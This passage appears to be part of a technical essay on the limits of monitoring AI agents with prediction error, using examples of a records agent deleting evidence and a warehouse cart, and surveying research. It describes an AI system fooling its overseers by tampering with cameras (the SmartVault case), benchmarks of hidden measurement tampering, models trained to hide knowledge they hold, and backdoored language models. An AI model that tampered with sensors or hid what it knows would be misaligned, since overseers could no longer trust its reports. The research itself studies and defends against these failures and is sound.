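The agents in the previous section received some sign that things had changed, even if they used it poorly, but the records agent receives none. Its monitor raises no alert while the agent destroys evidence, just as it raised none when the agent deleted only files that nobody needed.

### A deletion with no error

Before the agent deletes a file marked "archived", it predicts that the command will succeed and the file will disappear from the folder, and both happen. The model gave this outcome a probability of practically 1, so the negative log-likelihood is practically zero, as it was when the label still meant "no longer needed". A CUSUM can't detect the change in meaning either, because the outcome is equally likely under both meanings. Each deletion adds log(1/1) = 0, so the total is still zero after a million files.

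The world model is right about what the delete command does, but the agent is wrong about what the label stands for, and none of its predictions depended on that. Low surprise supports only those assumptions that, if false, could have made a prediction fail.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that even when results match an agent's expectations, its strategy may be wrong and its errors irreversible. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) gives deleting a file as an example of an action that can be difficult or impossible to recover from.

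### When no test can work

Let Y be everything the monitor has to go on, which means every prediction, action and observation up to the last moment when an alarm would be useful. Suppose that

P_old(Y) = P_new(Y)

so that every possible record is as likely in the new situation as in the old one. The first section's argument against input detectors then applies to outcomes too. Any alarm rule goes off equally often in both situations, and a better world model or a cleverer score cannot get around this.

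The distribution of Y depends on what the agent does, so two worlds can produce identical records because the agent never tries the action that would distinguish them. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind about whether an agent's planning or its world model is to blame for a poor decision. The paper constructs a set of two-step worlds in which the agent always loses the same amount of reward, c, and the records have the same distribution however many episodes the agent runs. Planning causes the whole loss in one of these worlds, while the world model causes it in another. No method of estimating planning's share of the loss can therefore guarantee an average error below c/2, and a method that always answers "half" gives the same guarantee as the best possible method.

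The world model in this proof may be exactly right about every action the agent has taken and wrong only about those it has not tried. Zhu, Chen and colleagues point out that the agent can recover the missing information by intervening. For the records agent, this could mean opening a file before deleting it.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the ranking of two actions. Suppose the cart's model gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone is standing behind a certain door, but the true chance has risen to 1 in 1,000. Nearly every trip through the door still goes as predicted, but the cart should probably take another route.

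### Harm outside the prediction

In the simplest case, prediction error misses a change because the agent does not predict the thing that changed. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this by changing only the rewards in recorded episodes. None of its fifteen detectors used rewards, so their scores stayed identical to the last digit. The AUROC of a control that did use rewards rose from 0.51 to 0.96 as the change grew.

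The obvious remedy is to predict more outcomes. *Verify by Doing* (2026), which concerns agents that check finished work, describes how reading a spreadsheet's cells exposes relationships that checking the column headers leaves untested. The records agent could likewise predict whether other documents link to a file and whether anyone will ask for it back.

Someone still has to think of the right consequence to predict, and predicting the same thing in more detail does not replace that step. *Towards Safe World Models* warns that reconstructing observations accurately does not show that a model covers the conditions that matter for safety. Each added prediction also brings more false alarms. If the cart ran ten CUSUMs on ten different outcomes, it would have to raise every threshold by about 2.3 to keep the overall false alarm rate unchanged, which would delay detection of the polished floor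 by about 5 stops.

### Harm that arrives too late

Suppose the records agent deletes 200 files a day, of which 20 are now evidence, and the legal department usually discovers a missing file after about a month. A monitor that checks for only an hour after each deletion will never connect the department's complaint with the deletion that caused it. The agent could store its predictions for longer and compare them with messages that arrive later. But even a perfect monitor would have no complaints to detect for the first month, and the agent would delete about 600 pieces of evidence in that time.

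An independent audit can find the problem sooner. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, states that verification needs evidence of what happened and an independently specified account of what should have happened. The expectation "file deleted" comes from the same frame as the decision to delete, so it is not independent. A lawyer who reads the files has a separate source of information.

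If one file in ten is evidence, a lawyer who checks 29 random files before deletion has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred is, the lawyer needs to check 299 for the same chance. Audits can therefore find common mistakes with few checks, but rare ones take many more. The auditor must also be able to recognise the problem, since a technician who checks only that each file carries the right label will approve all of them.

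### Sensors that keep showing the expected value

Suppose the door of a cold store is open, but its sensor has stuck at "closed". The cart predicts "closed" and reads "closed". *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes anomalies in a measurement, which change only the reading, from anomalies in the mechanism, which change the true value and so can affect everything that depends on it. The cold store has both, and the fault in the sensor hides the fault in the door. But the room is getting warmer, so an agent that also predicts the temperature will see an error.

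Such checks become less dependable when the agent's own actions determine what the sensors show. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. A predictor takes in camera images and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Some of these plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond.

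Suppose a plan leads to a diamond being taken while the camera still shows it in place. A good predictor will predict that picture correctly, so the outcome prediction error is zero even though the diamond is gone. The search may even favour such plans, because it scores them by how the video looks.

A model can predict sensor readings accurately without its output revealing the state of the world, because training only compares predicted images with real ones. The model may well need to represent sensor tampering internally to predict what the camera will show afterwards, but training does not require it to include this information in its output, which is only a picture.

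A natural idea is to train a second output, a "reporter", to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?". People can supply the right answers in simple cases that they fully understand. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would fit these answers equally well:

- The direct translator turns what the predictor represents about the vault into an answer.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions.

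The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training examples cannot distinguish them. They differ when a video fools people, which is when the answer matters most. If some training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits the training data better.

Christiano and colleagues think it sensible to install many independent sensors but are not satisfied with relying on them. A sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect against one's own AI.

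### Experiments on hidden tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this problem into tests for language models. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" alter a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements cover the hardness of the contents, their shine, and whether their printed description mentions a diamond. In a "fake positive", the diamond is gone but all three measurements suggest it is still there. For example, a hard rock may have replaced it while altered code fakes the shine and the description.

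The researchers' model predicted the separate measurements with an AUROC of 0.97. The task was then to tell real positives from fake ones, with true answers available only for simple programs that contained no tampering. One technique was trained on cases where the measurements disagreed, since these often result from tampering that only partly worked. The new techniques beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets, but a classifier trained on the true answers did better still. On the fourth, where the task was to judge whether a program was correct given its test results, the simple baselines did better.

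Later work has found more ways to extract what a model represents but does not report:

- EleutherAI, a research group, trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and to follow an unreliable rule when it began with "Bob:". A simple anomaly detector separated the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.95.
- *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes similar work from 2024 by Mallen and Belrose, in which a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong.
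- Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, recovered a secret word from a model trained to describe the word without stating it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), many of the same researchers trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques had the model continue a text that the auditor had begun.
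- *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) asks how far a model's behavior on a new input can be traced to trusted training data. On language models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off, it scored at least 0.98. It still worked when the backdoor hid itself from methods that inspect the model's internal representations.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers had planted the secret or the odd behavior in each case, so they knew there was something to find. The methods also recover only what a model already represents. That could be enough for the SmartVault, whose predictor has to account for the tampering. They would not help the records agent, because its training and observations contained no information about the court case.

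### Options the agent no longer tries

Suppose a spill once blocked aisle 7, and the cart's model still predicts a long delay there, so the cart always goes around. Someone mopped up the spill months ago, but the cart never enters the aisle and so never tests its mistaken prediction.

In economics, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player responds as well as possible to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens. Beliefs about untried moves may be false, but no player ever sees anything that contradicts them. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) extends the idea to players who suspect that their models are wrong. These players still can't learn from experience about actions they don't take.

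*Deep SPI* (2025) notes that a world model's average accuracy is certain only on the experience used to train it. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), an agent that had fitted its model to its own behavior met no novel states during testing, and the model's error stayed low. This helped the agent perform well, but the low error gave no information about the model's accuracy in states the agent did not visit.

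The resulting mistakes tend to be pessimistic. If the cart's model is too optimistic about an aisle, the cart goes there and the model can be corrected, but if the model is too pessimistic, the cart stays away and the mistake remains. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) calls this asymmetry the "hot stove effect" and shows that it remains even when a bad impression only makes someone try an option less often, rather than avoid it entirely.

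*What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in SpireZero, an agent that plays the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. A real update to the game weakened a card that the agent had taken in three of every four opportunities. That rate halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. When the researchers restored the card's original rule, the agent declined it all 156 times the game offered it. With further training, the agent still did not take the card for about 200 million decisions, and the rate took 400 to 500 million to recover to about half its old level. The recovery began with the few occasions when the game put a copy in the agent's hand. SpireZero has no world model, so this is evidence about how an agent stops getting experience with an option, and only indirectly about prediction error.

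Forcing an agent to try options it normally avoids can break the pattern. Wang, Guo and colleagues forced one agent to take every card from a certain family in half of its training games, and it then began choosing those cards itself in the other games. The cart could likewise be made to enter aisle 7 once in every 100 deliveries, or once every two and a half days at 40 deliveries a day. Forced trials work only for options that are safe to try, and someone has to include those options in the schedule.

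### Models that learn the change away

An earlier section recommended keeping a reference model fixed, because a cart that corrects a tenth of its error after every stop soon adapts to the polished floor. The CUSUM shows how little evidence this leaves. With the fixed model, each stop on the polished floor adds 0.5 on average, and the total reaches the threshold of 7.35 after about 15 stops. With the learning model, the average contributions are

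0.5 + 0.4 + 0.31 + 0.23 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.03

and are negative from the eighth stop onwards. They add up to about 1.7. Unless noise happens to push the total much higher, the alarm never sounds.

Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot Paradox*, found this effect in classifiers that learn from a stream of data. Their main example is an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that keeps learning and replaces outdated trees. A separate cumulative test, closely related to CUSUM, monitored the forest's errors. On simulated financial data, the test detected none of 1,080 changes, compared with 913 when the forest was non-adaptive.

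Larger changes can be harder to detect than smaller ones. In another experiment with sudden changes, the monitor detected almost nothing when the error rate rose by less than 11 percentage points. It detected 92% of changes when the rise was about 33 points, but only 4% when the rise was 50 points, because the forest adapted so quickly. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the drop in error, so blocking tree replacement alone would not solve the problem.

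Giving up adaptation reduces accuracy, by about 24 percentage points after the largest change. Another solution is to use ADWIN, a test that compares average errors in neighbouring stretches of time. It detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with the adaptive forest and 959 with the non-adaptive one. ADWIN can work with an adaptive forest because the error jumps briefly before the forest adapts, but a gradual change, such as slow wear on a brake, may never cause such a jump.

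Some systems also move the baseline deliberately. The agent in *Changepoint-Aware World Models* refits its model after an alarm and then keeps monitoring it. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) recalibrates its drift detector each time it successfully updates its model of a manufacturing process. This prevents repeated alarms about a change the system has already handled. But if the cart accepts an extra 2 cm of stopping distance as normal ten times, it has accepted 20 cm, possibly without anyone having approved the total.

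Keeping both the original reference model and the updated one lets somebody check that total. A less demanding compromise is to delay the correction. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) uses older errors to adjust for drift, so that the correction does not mask a new fault. If wear adds 1 mm per stop, a correction that lags by 100 stops leaves an error of at least 10 cm to detect.

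A fixed model's alarms don't show whether a change is acceptable, so people have to review them. A fixed model also raises no alarm in the case of the records agent, because the original model predicted "file deleted" too.

### Predictions too vague to fail

A model that predicts a stop somewhere between 0 and 5 m will rarely be wrong, and a written expectation such as "the folder will change" is almost as unlikely to be wrong.

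The usual check on a model's uncertainty can miss this. Suppose half of the cart's stops are on dry floors, where the standard deviation is 0.2 m, and half are on wet floors, where it is 0.6 m. A model that predicts a standard deviation of 0.45 m everywhere has squared standardised errors that average about 1 overall, so it seems well calibrated. But on a dry floor, the polish moves the average stop by only 0.45 predicted standard deviations instead of a full one, so each stop there provides about a fifth as much evidence, 0.1 instead of 0.5.

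The designer should therefore check that predictions are sharp as well as correct. The designer can compare the model's average negative log-likelihood with that of a simple baseline, such as the past average and spread for each type of floor. If the baseline does better, the model is leaving out information that it could use. The designer can also make a known change, such as putting a heavy load on the cart, and see whether the model's score rises. Real noise limits how sharp a prediction can be, and sharpness doesn't help if the model predicts the wrong thing, as with the records agent, whose prediction is as sharp and accurate as a prediction can be.

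### When changed meaning does show up

A change in meaning often affects something else as well. In the loan and hospital decisions in the previous section, a reversed factor changed the results of the agents' probes, so an agent could find the reversal by repeating an old probe. The records agent's surroundings probably contain clues too. The table gives invented but plausible averages for one day's 200 files.

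| What the agent could predict | All 200 files are unneeded | 20 of the 200 are evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Files gone from the folder after deletion | 200 | 200 |
| Requests to restore a file within an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Requests to restore a file about a month later | 1 | 5 |
| Files that somebody opened in the week before deletion | 2 | 20 |

The first two rows would not reveal the change, however long the monitor ran. The third would reveal it, but only after the agent had deleted hundreds of pieces of evidence. The last would reveal it on the first day, and before any deletion if the agent checked the access log first.

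So the reply holds when the new meaning alters something that the agent both predicts and observes in time. If lawyers are reading the files but the agent has no access to the log, the agent can't see the change. If the agent can read the log but has never formed an expectation about it, 20 recently opened files will produce no error. And if the lawyers have labelled the files but not yet opened them, the log will contain no sign of the change.

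In that last case, somebody has to tell the agent what the label means. The company could ask each department every month whether "archived" still means "no longer needed", and pause deletions until it has the answers. This takes little effort, but the result depends on whom the company asks. The manager who introduced the label might confirm the official definition without knowing that the legal department has started using it differently.

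## Limiting harm before the evidence arrives

Outcome prediction error needs an outcome, so it can never prevent the first wrong action. On the polished floor, the cart's CUSUM takes about 15 stops to raise an alarm. If each stop on that floor carries a 2% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision before the alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ = 26%

The table shows how much a lower threshold would help. Its values again come from Siegmund's approximation and assume that the actual delay equals the average.

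| Average stops between false alarms | Delay | Chance of a collision before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 15 stops | 26% |
| 1,000 | 10.5 stops | 19% |
| 100 | 6 stops | 11% |
| 1 (an alarm after every stop) | 1 stop | 2% |

The last 2% may be acceptable if a collision would only dent a crate. But no threshold is good enough if a collision could kill somebody, so the protection has to come from something that works before the cart brakes.

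Small changes can do as much harm as large ones because they take longer to detect. A 5 cm shift takes about 153 stops to detect, even with a CUSUM designed for it. If each of those stops has a 0.2% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is again 26%.

The method assumes that most wrong predictions do no damage. It relies on near misses, such as an agent stopping 20 cm past the predicted point without hitting anything, to give warning before an accident. Where the first error usually is an accident, the monitor does little more than record it.

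### Checking the model's uncertainty first

An obvious remedy is to check how uncertain the world model is before each action. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, do this while training an agent. They train K small networks to predict the features of the next observation, and measure how far the predictions spread around their average f̄:

u(o,a) = Σₖ ‖fₖ(o,a) − f̄(o,a)‖² / (K − 1)

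The agent explores where the disagreement u is high, but it does not train on imagined episodes in which u is abnormally high at too many steps. Both uses rely on u shrinking as the agent gains experience in a region.

Like the spread of PEDM's predictions, u doesn't depend on any outcome, so it misses the same changes as an input-novelty detector. This fits the weak results for ensemble disagreement in the earlier tests. The cart has braked in this aisle thousands of times, so its networks agree on 2.0 m, and they still agree on the morning after the contractor's visit. More training on the old floor only makes them agree more closely. If the networks keep learning, they may start to disagree after a few stops on the polished floor, but the cart has to risk those stops first.

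Combining several advance signals doesn't necessarily help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, the failure monitor that did worse than a clock in one of the earlier tests. FIPER raises an alarm only if recent observations look unlike those in successful runs and the policy proposes widely scattered actions. Requiring both makes sense for its purpose, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. But a changed floor that looks the same as before meets neither condition, so the robot would brake as usual.

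### Catching dangerous and unfamiliar plans

Advance checks are more useful when the plan itself is flawed. For example, a robot may be about to knock over a tower in a way its world model can predict, or to try a movement unlike any in its training data.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, score the danger of an action chunk before the robot carries it out. (They are not the group behind CheckVLA.) The method has four steps:

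1. Train a detector on camera images from the robot's own successful and failed runs. Its target score is 0 throughout a successful run and rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a failed one.
2. Freeze the detector, and train a predictor that estimates what the detector's features will be after the proposed actions.
3. Pass those predicted features through the detector's last layer to get a score for future danger.
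4. Raise an alarm if either the present score or the future score exceeds its threshold.

The main measure is the average of two numbers. The first is the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The second is a detection score, in which a failure earns more credit the earlier the alarm came and none if it was missed. In four simulated settings, ReAP scored between 0.651 and 0.780, while the best competing method in each setting scored between 0.578 and 0.758.

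In the setting the researchers studied most closely, the predictor alone scored 0.683. Its score fell to 0.618 when they gave it actions from a different run, and to 0.520 when they trained it without actions. But the detector alone scored 0.671 and the full system 0.701, so most of the performance came from recognising trouble that was already visible.

In tests on a real robot with three tasks, ReAP scored highest on stacking plates and picking up cubes, but a competing method that uses the policy's internal features did better on folding cloth. The alarms did not stop the robot, so the tests measured warning time rather than damage prevented. Checking a plan added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's own 67.

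Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, steer a planner away from unfamiliar plans. Their planner samples many action sequences and asks a world model where each one leads. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, tries to reconstruct every predicted state. It reconstructs unfamiliar states badly, so the planner minimizes

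distance from the goal + w × total reconstruction error

In simulation, this brought the final arrangement closer to the goal by 7% for a pile of grains, 27% for a rope and 42% for a cloth. These gains are probably optimistic, because each task was tested on only five scenes and the reported result is for the best of four non-zero values of w. The rope did best with w at 0.125, but at that value the grains did worse than with no novelty penalty. Jing and Boularias suggest that too large a penalty outweighs the goal. They also acknowledge that the method is biased against states the robot has not seen, including harmless ones.

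A safety filter goes further and replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, build one called UNISafe. It gives every state a safety margin, ℓ, which is negative if the state is a known failure, such as a toppled tower, or if the model uncertainty of the step that led there exceeds a threshold. Leaving out a discount factor, the filter then learns the value

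V(z) = min { ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

where z is the world model's summary of the present situation and z′ is the one it predicts after action a. V is the worst margin the robot would meet from here on if it acted as safely as possible. A negative V means that failure is already unavoidable, according to the model. Before each action, the filter predicts z′, and if V(z′) is too low it takes the safest available action instead. It can therefore step in while there is still a way out.

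The researchers tested UNISafe on a simulated arm that has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known hazards and model uncertainty (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| The same, with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

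The cruder measure does not separate model uncertainty from ordinary noise. It prevented slightly more failures, but the arm finished fewer tasks with it than with no filter.

UNISafe measures the uncertainty of the step rather than the strangeness of the predicted state, because a model can wrongly predict a familiar state. When the researchers' model of a simulated car had to predict the result of driving into a region missing from its training data, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A check on that state alone would have approved the plan. Jing and Boularias's autoencoder checks only predicted states, so it could miss errors of this kind.

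None of these methods would help on the polished floor, because they all predict with a model of the old floor. The plan is familiar, and the model predicts a safe stop at 2.0 m. Seo and colleagues state that their method assumes no unknown disturbances during operation, and that the model's prediction can be wrong even for a step that resembles the training data. Advance checks and outcome prediction error therefore cover different failures, and an agent that can do serious damage needs both.

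### Getting evidence while mistakes are cheap

If some actions have to come before the evidence, the designer can at least choose which ones.

The records agent could move files to a holding folder for 60 days instead of deleting them. The legal department usually notices a missing file after about a month, so it could get nearly everything back. The drawback is that the folder always holds about 12,000 files and the company gets its storage back two months late. The designer also has to check that the action is reversible in every way that matters, because restoring a file is not much use if a lawyer has already told the court that it doesn't exist.

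An agent can also start small. If it deleted 5 files a day during its first month instead of the full 200, it would destroy about 15 pieces of evidence before the first complaints, rather than 600. But this protects only against problems that exist during the trial month. If the label changed meaning a year later, the agent would again destroy about 600 pieces before anyone complained. A permanent limit on how much the agent may do before feedback arrives would cover that case too.

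A fleet of carts can also share its evidence. If ten carts each run their own CUSUM and each stops only on its own alarm, they make about 150 stops on the polished floor and have three collisions on average. If they feed their errors into one shared CUSUM, they make about 15 stops in total and average 0.3 collisions. This works only if all ten drive on the same floor and have accurate models of their own brakes.

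Shorter action chunks reduce the time a robot arm spends acting on old observations. With chunks of 50 actions at ten per second, an arm that slips at a random moment keeps moving for another 2.5 seconds on average before its policy receives a new observation. With chunks of 10, the average is half a second. The policy then has to run five times as often, but many robots could handle that, since it takes 67 milliseconds of computation per second of movement. CheckVLA instead keeps the long chunk and rewrites the rest of it after an alarm. Neither approach helps the records agent, whose evidence takes a month to arrive however often it checks.

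### Test stops on an empty stretch

The cart can also collect its first outcomes where there is nothing to hit. To detect a shift of δ standard deviations with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the shift if it is there) and a 1% chance of a false alarm, it needs about

(2.33 + 0.84)² / δ²

test stops, where 2.33 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 1% and 80%. For the polished floor, δ is 1 and the result is just over 10, so the cart makes 11 stops and reports a change if they average more than 2.14 m. A shift of 10 cm would take 41 stops and a shift of 5 cm would take 161. Eleven is not many fewer than the CUSUM's 15, but no one is in the way.

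A probe must also resemble the action it stands in for. Eleven gentle stops would be safe but, as in the diagnosis example, would not reveal the polish. Stopping an empty cart would not reveal it either if only a loaded one slides.

A probe is worth making if

chance of a change × chance of detecting it × loss avoided > cost of the probe

On a morning after the contractor has been in, suppose there is a 5% chance that the floor has changed. Without the probe, a changed floor would cause an average of 0.3 collisions before the alarm, a loss of $3,000 at $10,000 per collision. The probe is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $3,000, or $120. If the test stops take $20 of working time and a false alarm would close the aisle at a cost of $500, the probe costs about $25 in all, so the cart should run it. On an ordinary morning, with a 0.1% chance of a change, the same probe is worth only $2.40. The probe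 breaks even when the chance of a change is about 1%.

The chance of a change is the hardest number to estimate. The best source for it may be something unrelated to the cart, such as the contractor's schedule, which somebody could send to the operators.

### When looking does harm

The only drawbacks of a probe discussed so far are the time it takes and the false alarms it raises. There is a classic argument that free information can never hurt a single decision-maker if looking changes nothing else, because the decision-maker can always ignore it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether language-model agents notice when looking removes an option.

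The agents play short stories in which they can travel back in time once and change something. Under one rule, whatever they have read stays true. In one story, a dance can go ahead only if somebody loaded a dragon's head onto a van and the dancers go to the right gate. There is a 30% chance that the head was loaded, and the agent can go back and load it. If the agent reads the notice that names the gate and then travels, it always succeeds. If it first looks at a photo of the storeroom, there is a 70% chance that the photo shows the head still there, in which case the agent can no longer load it. Looking at the photo first therefore lowers its chance of success from 100% to 30%.

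Thirty of the stories contain a trap of this kind. Each model played each story 12 times.

| Model | Read the trap | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72% | 45% |
| Best possible play | 0% | 91% |

Haiku, Luna and Sonnet played almost perfectly when reading was harmless, and their behavior after reading a trap suggests they understood the rule. They mostly failed to apply it before reading. Adding one sentence to the rule, saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible, removed between a third and a half of their trap reads. Putting the same reminder under every record left only 1% to 6%, and the models still read the records they needed. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini.

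The stories are small and artificial, and real observations seldom come with such a strict rule. But a laboratory test can use up the only sample, and opening a message can alert the sender through a read receipt. Similarly, one of the records agent's best clues was that people had recently opened files marked "archived". If the agent opens every file to check it, and the log doesn't record who opened what, the agent destroys that clue. Zhang suggests, but hasn't tested, that warnings may work better in each tool's description than stated once in an agent's general instructions.

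### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Some learning algorithms have a formal guarantee that their average loss per step, compared with a good policy, shrinks to zero. Most of these algorithms rely on trying everything and keeping what works, so the guarantee is worthless if one of the things they try is fatal. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which, so it can't safely try either action or ignore it.

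One way to limit harm before the evidence arrives is to let the agent ask a mentor what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees an input at each step and either acts or asks. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these chances is the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never sees these chances and learns only from the mentor's answers.

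Their first result is that, in the worst case, even an agent with a perfectly safe mentor is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps it asks about shrinks to zero as runs get longer. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the agent learns nothing about the others from an answer about one section. With 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even if each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding one over a million steps is about 1 in 80,000.

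The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that advice carries over between similar inputs, so that the right action for one is nearly as safe for another close by. The agent follows its best estimate of the mentor's policy, but asks the mentor whenever an input is too far from those it has already asked about, and occasionally at random. As runs get longer, the share of steps on which it asks approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor. The 2025 paper extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where its actions have permanent effects.

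*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world. At each step, the agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches β, then judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. It hands the decision to a mentor if the mentor might do much better, or if every plan could end with no reward.

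The main theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, the chance that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is the initial probability of a model that matches the real world until E happens and then gives no reward ever again. Until E happens, no evidence can count against this model relative to the true one. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps it in mind and avoids E. If w is 0.001, a 99% guarantee needs a β of 0.99999. The designers do not have to describe E in advance, but the agent's set of models must include the true world, and a program must be able to recognise E from what the agent has seen and done. Running the agent exactly is not feasible except with very simple sets of models.

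### Would the records agent ask?

The mentor in these results is most useful when something looks new. A file marked "archived" looks the same to the agent as the thousands before it, so the distance test in the algorithm from Plaut and colleagues would not prompt the agent to ask the mentor. The same input also now has a different right answer, which violates their assumption that the mentor's policy is fixed.

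Cohen and Hutter's theorem doesn't help either, because destroying evidence wouldn't look unprecedented to the agent. Nothing it has seen distinguishes this from deleting an unneeded file, which has happened thousands of times with the mentor's approval. Cohen and Hutter also note that if the world can change, an action the mentor once took in some state may no longer be safe there.

If the agent asks the legal department about a random 1% of its deletions, or two files a day, it will destroy about 100 pieces of evidence before it asks about one. At 5%, or ten files a day, it will destroy about 20. Both are much better than 600, but the agent must not ask less often as it gains experience, because a label can change meaning at any time.

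The agent must also respond properly to the mentor's answer. In the algorithm written out in full in the 2025 paper, each policy loses weight whenever the mentor contradicts it. After 1,000 answers in favour of deleting archived files, "keep them" would need about 1,000 answers in its favour to match the weight of "delete them". The agent would do better to treat the mentor's answer as another outcome to predict. If it expects "delete" with 99.9% confidence and the lawyer writes "keep", the surprise is large and comes before the file is deleted.

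### The cost of too much caution

An agent could avoid all of these mistakes by asking before every action, but then it would hardly be worth having. The 2025 algorithm shows how quickly questions add up. Over T steps, the agent plans to ask about

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

of them at random, where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. In a million steps, that is about 32,000 questions if n is 1, but about 530,000 if n is 10, before counting any questions about unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They also point out that the method needs the equivalent of a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. They suggest starting the agent with existing data to reduce the number of questions.

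People may answer less carefully when an agent asks them questions often. A lawyer who has to approve 200 files a day will probably stop reading them. Caution can also prevent learning, since an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar never finds out which unfamiliar things are harmless.

A reasonable compromise is to let the records agent move files into the holding folder without asking, have the legal department look at ten random files a day, and require a person's approval before anything is permanently deleted. One approval can cover a whole batch, as long as the person giving it knows about the court case.
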